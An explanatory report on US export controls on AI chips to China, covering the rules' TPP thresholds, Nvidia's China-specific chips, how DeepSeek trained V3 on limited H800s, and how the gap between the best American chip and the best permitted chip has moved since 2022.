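# US chip export controls and China: is the hardware gap widening, and does compute still decide who builds frontier AI?

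## What do the chip rules limit, and what is the dispute about?

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the restrictions, which mainly affect data-centre processors from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Sellers need a licence to ship China any chip whose performance exceeds the bureau's numerical limits. Until January 2026, the bureau reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial. It then softened that policy for one class of older chips, Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents, but kept the presumption for anything stronger.

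Some argue that the limits leave Chinese developers further behind every year, because the limits are set as fixed numbers while American chips keep improving. Others argue that inferior chips matter less and less, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given result. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a case of innovation countering restrictions. DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, and its engineers reorganised their training to work around the slow links between those chips.

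The claims are compatible. American chips may well be pulling away from the chips China can buy while the computing needed for any fixed task falls. People disagree about what this means for the models Chinese companies can build, and much of that disagreement comes from treating a comparison of two chips as a comparison of two countries.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a large collection of numbers called parameters. Running the model consists mostly of multiplying those parameters by other numbers that represent text, images or sound. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia sells for this purpose, does many of these multiplications at once, so it suits the job far better than an ordinary processor. Developers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP) and use "compute" to mean both the arithmetic and the hardware capacity to do it.

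Four properties largely determine what such a chip is good for. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations it can perform each second. This depends on precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but with less precise results. Memory capacity is the amount of data the chip can hold close to its processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, holds 80 gigabytes and its B300, released in 2025, holds 270. Developers have to split a model across several chips if it exceeds the memory capacity of one.

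Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data travels between that memory and the processor. Nvidia's data-centre chips began to use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2016. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. Graphics memory is cheaper but transfers data more slowly. Even with HBM, memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed, so a modern processor can easily sit idle until data arrives. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

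Training, the process that sets a model's parameters, depends heavily on arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which must combine their results at every step before starting the next. If the links between them are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Training also needs a lot of memory, because the chips must hold both the parameters and the quantities used to adjust them.

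Inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, depends more on memory. A model can process all the words of a question together, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it does this. But it writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a chip that reads 3,500 gigabytes and performs 1,000 trillion operations per second. For each token, fetching the parameters takes 20 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes 0.14 milliseconds. Operators recover much of the idle time by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user, but every open conversation also occupies memory. Memory bandwidth and capacity therefore limit inference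 more often than peak arithmetic speed does.

Training and inference now overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Making those attempts is inference, so a chip with modest arithmetic speed but fast memory can also contribute to training.

### How the rules measure a chip

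The main yardstick in the US rules is total processing performance (TPP): peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula as

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

where MAC_TOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length. The factor of two appears because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Chipmakers usually advertise the doubled figure already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed by the number of bits:

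- H100: 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16 ≈ 15,832
- H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China: 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8 = 2,368

Multiplying by bit length puts different precisions on one scale. In an example from the technical notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's precisions yield different products, the highest one counts. Some chips can skip zeros in the data and so advertise a higher speed, but under the notes only the "dense" figure, measured without that shortcut, enters the calculation.

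TPP leaves out memory and interconnect. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 is better for inference because it has more memory and the memory is faster.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100 and the H20 each have about 814 square millimetres of silicon, which gives densities of about 19.4 and 2.9. The measure exists because buyers can combine chips. If a manufacturer cut a forbidden design in half and sold the halves separately, each half would have half the TPP and might fall below a limit on TPP alone, but its density would be the same. To lower the density, the manufacturer has to make each square millimetre do less arithmetic, which makes the chip worse value for buyers.

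To add up different kinds of chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak arithmetic speed as a multiple of an H100's. By TPP, an H20 is worth about 0.15 of an H100, so 100,000 H20s amount to about 15,000 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out whatever the underlying speed measure leaves out, and the result depends on the precision chosen. Nvidia's chips since 2024 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and comparing a new chip's 4-bit speed with an old chip's 16-bit speed overstates the improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to one popular measure of Nvidia's progress for this reason and find that it gives nearly double their own estimate. TPP partly corrects for this by multiplying speed by bit length, but it still uses the precision that gives a chip its highest score, whether or not a developer can use that precision.

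The bureau has since applied TPP to whole data centres. Its November 2026 rule on remote access sets an aggregate threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

### The thresholds since 2022

| Rule | What it covers | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 or more, together with interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s or more | Licence required, presumption of denial |
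| October 2023, upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with performance density of 5.92 or more | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| October 2023, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Sale possible after notice to the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| December 2024 | HBM with bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre of the memory package | Licence required |
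| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review, subject to conditions |

The US government introduced its 2022 export rule to keep advanced computing out of China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and its intelligence gathering and surveillance. The rule covered only chips that met both of its tests, so Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had less interconnect bandwidth but kept nearly all of the original chips' capability.

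A year later the bureau wanted to close that route because it had learned that chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The new rule dropped the interconnect test and added a performance density test, to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips with the same combined power. It exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, as long as their TPP was below 4,800. The H20 is below all of these thresholds. Its TPP is just under 2,400, and its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put it in the lower tier.

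The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the HBM control in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, reads it as an attempt to close loopholes that would let an adversary adapt to the earlier rules. The control seems aimed at China's own chipmakers. As Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, it exempts memory already packaged with a processor, so it falls on memory sold separately, which a company needs to build its own AI chips. HBM2, a standard from the 2010s, can generally still be exported, but later versions generally cannot.

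Unlike the earlier rules, the rule of January 2026 sets ceilings below which the bureau will consider an application on its merits. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the level at which the earlier rules began to apply. The 2026 rule is also the only one of the four to include a test of the memory bandwidth of a complete AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives the aim as securing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

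US approval to sell chips to China does not guarantee that they will be supplied. In November 2026 Nvidia told analysts that it had stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips to China but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Three gaps that are easily confused

The per-chip gap is the performance ratio between the best chip on sale in the United States and the best chip available to China by a given route. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the TPP of Nvidia's B300 at 23.6 times that of the best chip the company could export to China before the policy change, and at 3.54 times that of the H200. The policy change therefore shrank the gap by a factor of more than six, with no change in the hardware. Both figures are out of date because Nvidia's leading family is now Rubin, which The Straits Times places two generations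 ahead of the H200.

The total compute gap is the ratio between all the AI computing capacity that two countries or companies produce or hold. It depends on the number of chips as much as on their quality, so a buyer can make up for weak chips by purchasing more of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on H20s, which is a serious handicap but much smaller than the 23.6-fold gap between individual chips. Quantity can also work against China. The same researchers judge Nvidia's H200 only marginally more powerful than the Ascend 910C from the Chinese company Huawei, but they cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was 5.3% of Nvidia's. Chinese developers can narrow the gap in the compute they use by renting capacity in other countries, which doesn't require any chips to enter China.

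The capability lag is the time a follower takes to reach a given level of performance after a leading model has reached it. It is measured in months, while the other two gaps are ratios, and it is what most people in the dispute ultimately care about.

The case that controls leave China further behind usually reasons from the per-chip gap to the capability lag. That inference holds only if performance depends heavily on compute and Chinese developers cannot compensate with more chips, domestic production or rented capacity. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such barriers last. They point out that restrictions give the target country a powerful reason to develop alternatives, and that Britain's export ban on textile machinery during the first industrial revolution failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. But they also accept that access to H200s could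 increase China's ability to build and deploy leading models, which suggests that chips still matter. The British precedent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a control that fails over several decades may still delay a rival by several years.

The argument from better algorithms has its own missing step, and a simple calculation helps to locate it. Suppose that performance depends only on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Let the leader have R times as much effective compute as the follower, and let both totals grow by a factor of g each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after t years, where

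gᵗ = R, and so t = log R / log g

With a tenfold gap (R = 10), the lag is about 2.1 years if effective compute triples annually (g = 3) and one year if it grows tenfold (g = 10). Better algorithms that both sides adopt increase g and so shorten the lag, but the leader still has R times the follower's effective compute, which it can use to build a stronger model or serve more customers. Efficiency reduces R only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does, for instance by finding methods the leader has missed.

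## What did the chips made for China give up, and did that hold back training?

DeepSeek's work on the H800 is the best-documented attempt to make up for a weakened chip with better methods. What it proves depends on what Nvidia removed from the chip, and those cuts have varied across its chips for China as US rules have changed.

### From slower links to less arithmetic

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, only just met both tests for restriction under the October 2022 rule, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. To keep selling it in China, Nvidia slowed the links to 400 GB/s, left the rest of the chip essentially unchanged and renamed it the A800. It then made the H800 from the H100 by cutting the links from 900 to 400 GB/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the H800 also lost speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

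After the October 2023 rule barred both chips, Nvidia made the opposite trade-off with the H20. It has the H100's full link speed and faster memory than the H100, but only about 15% of its arithmetic speed. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required an export licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed.

Nvidia also wanted to sell China the B30A, a chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Press reports in 2025 described it as having one piece of silicon, where the B300 has two, and about half the B300's performance. The US government never agreed to sales of Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times.

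The table compares each chip designed for China with its unrestricted counterpart. Arithmetic speeds are for dense 16-bit operations, and link speeds are totals for both directions. Nvidia published no figures for the B30A, so its row uses half the B300's figures.

| Chinese design / counterpart | Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
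| A800 / A100 | 312 / 312 | 2,039 / 2,039 | 400 / 600 |
| H800 / H100 | 989.5 / 989.5 | 3,350 / 3,350 | 400 / 900 |
| H20 / H100 | 148 / 989.5 | 4,000 / 3,350 | 900 / 900 |
| B30A (proposed) / B300 | about 1,125 / 2,250 | about 4,000 / 8,000 | unpublished / 1,800 |

### How developers spread a model across chips

A large model has several dozen layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. In a training step, the chips run a batch of text forward through the layers, work backward to calculate how each parameter should change, and then update the parameters. Developers divide this work among many chips, usually by combining several of the following methods.

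Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. Once per step, the groups combine the changes they have calculated, called gradients. This means sending a lot of data, roughly the size of the model itself. But a step can last many seconds, and the groups can send the gradients for the last layers while still calculating those for earlier ones.

Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of a model on different chips. Each chip sends only its final output to the next, so fairly slow links are enough. However, later chips sit idle until the first piece of work reaches them, and earlier chips run out of work at the end. Developers reduce this idle time by cutting each batch into small pieces called micro-batches.

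Tensor parallelism splits individual multiplications across chips. Each of eight chips might hold an eighth of a layer's parameters and calculate a partial result, and the chips must add these results together before any of them can continue. This typically happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so an 80-layer model needs 320 exchanges for every micro-batch. Developers therefore normally use tensor parallelism only between chips with very fast links.

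Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. This happens in every such layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

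A server, or node, usually holds eight chips. Chips in the same node communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and chips in different nodes communicate over a slower network such as InfiniBand. Of these two connections, Nvidia slowed only NVLink when it made the H800.

A chip can send data and calculate at the same time. Communication adds no time if the chip has other work that does not depend on the data in transit, and the transfer takes no longer than that work.

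Suppose eight chips use tensor parallelism to split a conventional layer with about 805 million parameters. The layer represents each token by 8,192 numbers, and the chips process 8,192 tokens at 16-bit precision.

- Arithmetic: two operations per parameter per token, divided among eight chips, come to about 1.65 trillion operations each. At a realistic 600 trillion per second, this takes 2.75 milliseconds.
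- Traffic: each of the two exchanges in the forward pass combines 134 megabytes of results. With the usual method, in which the chips pass data around a ring, each chip sends 1.75 times that amount, or about 470 megabytes for the layer.
- At 900 GB/s, which is 450 in each direction, sending takes 1.04 milliseconds. At 400 GB/s, or 200 in each direction, it takes 2.35.

If the chips calculate first and communicate afterwards, the layer takes 3.79 milliseconds with the fast links and 5.10 with the slow ones, or 34% longer. If they do all the communication while calculating, it takes 2.75 milliseconds with either set of links. Real systems fall in between. The communication in tensor parallelism is hard to overlap with calculation because the next multiplication needs the combined result, and managing the traffic also occupies part of the processor.

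### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which it uses for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages of 128 chips each and spread each set of experts over 64 chips in eight nodes.

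DeepSeek's engineers did not use tensor parallelism to train V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the developers on their hardware, explains that it was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink speed. This is the clearest effect of the export rule on the training run. Tensor parallelism also reduces the memory each chip needs, so without it the engineers had to save memory in other ways. They discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later, stored others at 8 bits, and moved a running average of the parameters to the servers' ordinary memory.

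DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design created a bigger communication problem. The chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating if DeepSeek had not overlapped the two. But the bottleneck was the network between nodes, which carried 50 GB/s per chip in each direction and which Nvidia had not slowed. Developers with H100s on the same network would have had much the same difficulty, so it is misleading to describe all of DeepSeek's engineering as a response to export controls.

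DeepSeek's engineers reduced this traffic by changing the model. Each token goes to one expert that all tokens share and eight that a router chooses. If those eight were in eight different nodes, the token would have to cross the network eight times. The router therefore ranks the nodes by the scores of their best experts for that token, then chooses experts from at most four nodes. The token crosses the network once for each chosen node, and NVLink carries it to the right chips inside. This halves the worst-case network traffic, but it also rules out some combinations of experts that the router might otherwise choose.

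The slowed NVLink was more than fast enough for its part of the job. In practice it carried about 160 GB/s, 3.2 times the network's 50 GB/s, so it could deliver each arriving token to an average of 3.2 experts per node without causing a delay. The model needed an average of only two per node, because each token went to eight experts across four nodes. According to the technical report, the model could have used up to 13 experts per token with the same communication overhead.

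To hide the remaining traffic, the engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe. It pairs a micro-batch on its way forward through the model with another on its way back, so that one can calculate while the other sends data. It also shortens the idle time at the ends of the pipeline. With p stages, a common schedule leaves each chip idle for

(p − 1)(F + B)

where F and B are the times a micro-batch needs for the forward and backward passes through one stage. DualPipe reduces this to

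(p/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W)

where F&B is the time for an overlapped pair and W is the part of the backward pass that calculates changes to the parameters. DualPipe feeds micro-batches in from both ends of the pipeline, which requires two copies of the parameters. This turned out to be unnecessary, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), because a later refinement removed the second direction.

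Sending data also takes processing power. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, for communication. These cores passed data between the network and NVLink, and added up results as they came back from the experts. The engineers wrote custom low-level instructions to keep this work from interfering with calculations on the other cores.

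They also did most of the multiplications at 8 bits instead of 16. This speeds up the arithmetic and halves the data that the chips send to the experts. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can ruin the precision of everything scaled with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled the data passing through the model in small groups of 128 values, and the parameters in blocks of 128 by 128. The chip also kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up 8-bit products, which produced errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the engineers moved the partial sums to more precise units after every 128 values.

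Sensitive parts of the model stayed at higher precision, including the router and the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. In trials on two smaller models, the 8-bit method changed the training loss (a measure of prediction error) by less than 0.25%. The H100 has the same 8-bit units, so American developers could use the method too.

### What the workarounds cost

Nobody has published a comparison of the same training run on H800s and H100s, so the exact penalty is unknown, but two figures give some indication. The 20 reserved cores are 15% of the chip, although an H100 cluster would also have needed some cores for the same job. Zhao and colleagues report that a training step took 19.9 seconds, and that the chips were idle for about 2.1 of those seconds because of the pipeline.

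DeepSeek's H800s did useful arithmetic at 43.7% of their 16-bit peak, or 38.9% on a stricter count that leaves out unneeded attention calculations. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3 405B, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. The comparison favors DeepSeek, because its chips did much of their work at 8 bits, where their peak is twice as high, and because Meta had to coordinate far more chips. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that slow links severely held back the H800.

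The extra labour is harder to measure. DeepSeek's engineers built their own training software and designed the model around the network. Some of their work went unused, including a more accurate 8-bit number format for sending data, which they dropped because converting numbers into and out of it could add 50 to 100% to the communication work. The widely quoted total of 2.788 million H800-hours covers the official training run but not earlier research and experiments. A company with less skilled engineers might have lost much more performance to the slow links.

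Zhao and colleagues also mention a constraint that programming could not remove. They designed their network for up to 16,384 chips but connected just over 2,000, "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They do not specify the policy, and the remark concerns one cluster, not everything DeepSeek owned. At the reported speed, 2,048 chips needed about 54 days to process the 14.8 trillion training tokens. At the same efficiency, 16,384 chips would have needed about a week, or could have trained a much larger model in the same 54 days.

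### Training with very little communication

Some methods go further and let groups of chips work separately for long periods. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the groups combine their changes, which cuts the traffic between them by a factor of about 500. DiLoCo matched ordinary training on models of up to 400 million parameters. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a variant to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines in several countries.

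Such methods can join data centres over slow connections, which could help a developer whose chips are scattered. But they replace only data-parallel traffic. Each group of chips must still hold and train a complete copy of the model, so a large model still needs fast links within the group, where the H800 was weak. The methods also do not reduce the total arithmetic, and they can increase it if the copies diverge and learn less from each step.

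### Why the H20 suits inference better than training

The H20 has the opposite weakness. Its links and memory are excellent, but it is slow at arithmetic, which training depends on heavily. A developer would need about 13,700 H20s to match the peak 16-bit speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. That would take about 1,700 servers instead of 256, with correspondingly more space, networking equipment and opportunities for failure. The fast links help little, because the H20 calculates so slowly that even slower links could easily transfer data during the calculations.

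Inference is different because memory speed usually limits how fast a chip can generate an answer. In the time it takes to read one byte from memory, an H100 can perform about 295 operations and an H20 about 37. With 16-bit parameters, each user needs about one operation per byte read. By this estimate, the H20 generates text up to 19% faster than the H100 with fewer than 37 simultaneous users, and its lead then shrinks until it disappears at about 44. With several hundred users, the H100 can be more than six times as fast.

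The estimate leaves out the stored record of each conversation, which the chip has to read again for every new token. The chip has to read each user's record separately, so long conversations favour the H20. Zhao and colleagues identify memory access as the main bottleneck in this step. But the H20 is much slower at reading a long prompt, because arithmetic speed limits that task.

A company with both H20s and stronger chips could use the stronger chips to read prompts and the H20s to write answers. DeepSeek already uses separate groups of chips for the two stages. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek reads prompts on units of 32 H800s and writes answers on units of 144. H20s could also generate the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires.

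### Did slower links leave China behind?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule was based on the assumption that slower links between chips would hold Chinese developers back. This was reasonable, since large training runs depend on communication. Some observers thought the rule had partly worked. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* (2023) described the restrictions as limiting supercomputers and large deployments, but not the performance of individual processors.

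DeepSeek-V3 is strong evidence against the claim, at least for a cluster of about 2,000 chips. By the company's own tests, the model performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading American models of 2024. The evidence does not cover clusters of tens of thousands of chips or models that need tensor parallelism. But even in the example above, where communication was not hidden, only about a third more chips would have made up for the H800's slow links. Making up for the H20's weak arithmetic takes nearly seven times as many chips. Cutting link speed is therefore a much milder restriction than cutting arithmetic, provided that the buyer can obtain more chips.

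The US government had reached a similar conclusion by October 2023, when it dropped the interconnect test. The Bureau of Industry and Security based the change on public comments, technological developments and its own analysis of the 2022 rule. Dropping the test was enough to restrict the A800 and H800, since both chips have a TPP above 4,800, though Export Compliance Daily reported that officials credited the new performance density threshold.

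The change did not affect chips already sold. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected Chinese companies to fall back on stockpiles of imported chips in the short term. DeepSeek-V3 fits that expectation, since it was published in December 2024, more than a year after the US barred Nvidia from selling H800s to China.

Links may matter more for newer systems than they did for the H800. Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast a model like DeepSeek-V3 could write if communication were the only limit. For each layer, a chip handling 32 tokens has to send them to nine experts and collect the results:

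(1 + 2 bytes) × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

Their schedule alternates between two micro-batches, which doubles this, and the model has 61 layers, so a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds. That allows about 67 tokens per second. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 chips at 900 GB/s in each direction, and the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. The paper describes this figure as theoretical and untested, but it shows why a future limit on links between chips could do more damage than the 2022 one, particularly to models that write at length before answering. Huawei also sells systems that link hundreds of its own chips.

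### Why new designs for China no longer qualify

The January 2026 rule doesn't limit a chip's interconnect bandwidth, although applicants have to report it. The H200 therefore qualifies for case-by-case review with its full 900 GB/s, more than twice the bandwidth of the H800.

The rule removes the incentive to design special chips for China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the softer review policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, so a chip launched later does not qualify, whatever its performance. The rule also caps sales of each product to China at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, measured in total TPP. For a chip that Nvidia did not sell in the United States, the cap would be zero. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* (2026)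 also concludes that the conditions effectively rule out models made only for China.

Renaming an existing chip would not help much. The rule identifies a product by its specifications, including link speed, memory and power consumption, and an independent American laboratory must confirm them before export. So an H200 with slower links would appear to count as a separate product with no American sales of its own.

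The B30A would fail on performance as well. Its TPP would be half the B300's, or about 28,000, well above the ceiling of 21,000. That score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, at which the B300 is especially fast. At 8 or 16 bits, the B30A would reach only about 18,000.

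## Is the gap between the best chip and the best permitted chip widening?

The January 2026 rule allowed only chips that were already on sale, so the H200 remains the best Nvidia chip China may buy until Washington changes the policy. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not expect a change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Nvidia keeps releasing faster chips for everyone else, so the gap is growing again, but its size depends heavily on which chip property is compared.

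### Eighteen years of Nvidia chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 data-centre chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They relied on Nvidia's own documents where they could, used hardware databases for the rest, and inferred some figures that Nvidia no longer publishes. The speeds are theoretical peaks, which a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. The researchers then fitted an exponential curve to each property:

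Y = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year, and α and β are the numbers that make the curve fit best. Annual growth is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / β.

For the fastest chips of each year, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew by 68.7% a year, doubling every 1.32 years. Memory bandwidth grew by 29.6% a year and took about twice as long to double. Prices rose by 22.7% a year. Across all 102 chips, 16-bit speed grew slightly more slowly, at 62.3% a year.

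Some of this growth came from changes that Nvidia can't repeat. Its data-centre chips first got 16-bit hardware in 2016, so the study uses 32-bit speed for earlier chips. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, which are units built to multiply grids of numbers. Together, the two changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

The choice of chips also affects the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, earlier estimated growth of 36% a year from 170 devices by several makers, and analysed Tensor Cores separately from ordinary processing units. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this approach gives too much weight to hardware few developers use. Their focus on Nvidia leaves out little at the top of the market, although they find that the MI355X from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, was 12% faster than the B300 at 16 bits in 2025.

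### Where 23.6 and 3.54 come from

The B300 performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 56,000. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,832, the same as the H100, and the H20 has a TPP of 2,368.

The gap between the best chip and the best permitted chip was 23.6-fold (56,000 / 2,368) under what the study calls the 2025 regulations, whose limits on complete chips date from October 2023. It fell to 3.54-fold (56,000 / 15,832) once the US government allowed sales of the H200.

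The study also reports a gap of 3.54 under the October 2022 rule. The two gaps match because the 2022 rule let Nvidia sell the H800, which has the same peak TPP as the H200.

All three results compare a rule with the B300, a chip from 2025, so they show the gap each rule would have left in 2025. That can differ greatly from the gap when the rule took effect. In early 2023, for example, a Chinese company could buy an H800 with the same TPP as the best chip on sale in the United States, so the ratio between them was 1.

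The exact gap depends on which performance figures and chips are used. Epoch AI credits the B300 with 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which would reduce its gap with the H200 to a factor of 3.41. AMD's MI325X also qualifies for export under the January 2026 rule, which requires a TPP below 21,000, so including it could not bring the gap with the B300 below a factor of 2.67.

The gap narrows further when price is taken into account. The B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but 2.57 times as much as the H200. Permission to buy H200s therefore roughly doubled the TPP a Chinese buyer could get per dollar. These figures imply that a B300 cost about 4.6 times as much as an H20 and 1.4 times as much as an H200.

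These ratios are less certain than the technical ones because Nvidia does not usually publish prices for its best chips, large customers negotiate their own, and the researchers had to leave about a third of the chips out of their price analysis. The United States also collects a 25% tariff on H200s that pass through the country on their way to China. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this tariff as effectively an export fee. If Chinese buyers paid all of it, the gap per dollar would rise from 2.57 to 3.2.

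### What a fixed ceiling does

Suppose that the best permitted chip stays the same while the best American chip improves by a fraction g each year. If the gap is G₀ at the start, then after t years it is

G = G₀ × (1 + g)ᵗ

At the study's growth rate of 68.7% a year, the gap doubles about every 1.3 years and grows 4.8-fold in three. The H200 decision cut the gap from 23.6 to 3.54, but at this rate it would reach 17 after three years and return to 23.6 after about 3.6. At Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 36% a year, the gap would grow only 2.5-fold in three years.

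The gap per dollar should widen more slowly, because newer chips cost more. Across all the chips in the study, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, or 2.8-fold in three years. The gap would widen at that rate only if the permitted chip kept its price, but a seller can discount an old chip.

CNAS similarly argues that the American lead in total compute will widen if American compute continues to grow about threefold each year while exports to China stay fixed. American compute grows much faster than individual chips improve because American companies also buy more chips every year, so the argument could hold even if Nvidia's chips stopped improving.

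### Rubin reopens the gap

Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the Blackwell family that includes the B300, is now in full production. Nvidia lists Rubin's dense speeds as 35,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, 17,500 at 8 bits and 4,000 at 16 bits. Multiplying each speed by its bit length gives 140,000 at 4 and 8 bits, but only 64,000 at 16.

Rubin's TPP is therefore 140,000, which is 2.5 times the B300's, 8.8 times the H200's and 59 times the H20's. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference, but that figure depends on skipping zeros in the data, so it doesn't count under the US rules. Using it would inflate Rubin's lead over the H200 from 8.8 times to 12.6 times.

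Comparisons that use Rubin's launch specifications overstate its bandwidth, because Nvidia now lists lower figures. At the launch in January 2026, Nvidia promised memory bandwidth of 22,000 GB/s, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gave a link speed of 3,600 GB/s. Nvidia now lists 19,200 GB/s for memory bandwidth and 3,000 GB/s for link speed. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical comparison from the launch period, calculated that the new system had 2.74 times the memory bandwidth of its B300-based predecessor. With the current specifications, it has about 2.4 times as much.

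### Policy moves the gap in steps

The fixed-ceiling formula applies only between policy changes. The table shows the gap in TPP since 2023. Its Blackwell figure for 2024 comes from the Tom's Hardware comparison, which puts Rubin's 4-bit training speed at 3.5 times that of the chips in Nvidia's GB200.

| Time | Best Nvidia chip in the US (TPP) | Best permitted Nvidia chip (TPP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
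| Mid-2023 | H100 (15,832) | H800 (15,832) | 1.0 |
| Early 2024 | H100 (15,832) | H20 (2,368) | 6.7 |
| End of 2024 | Blackwell, GB200 version (40,000) | H20 (2,368) | 16.9 |
| Late 2025 | B300 (56,000) | H20 (2,368) | 23.6 |
| January 2026 | B300 (56,000) | H200 (15,832) | 3.5 |
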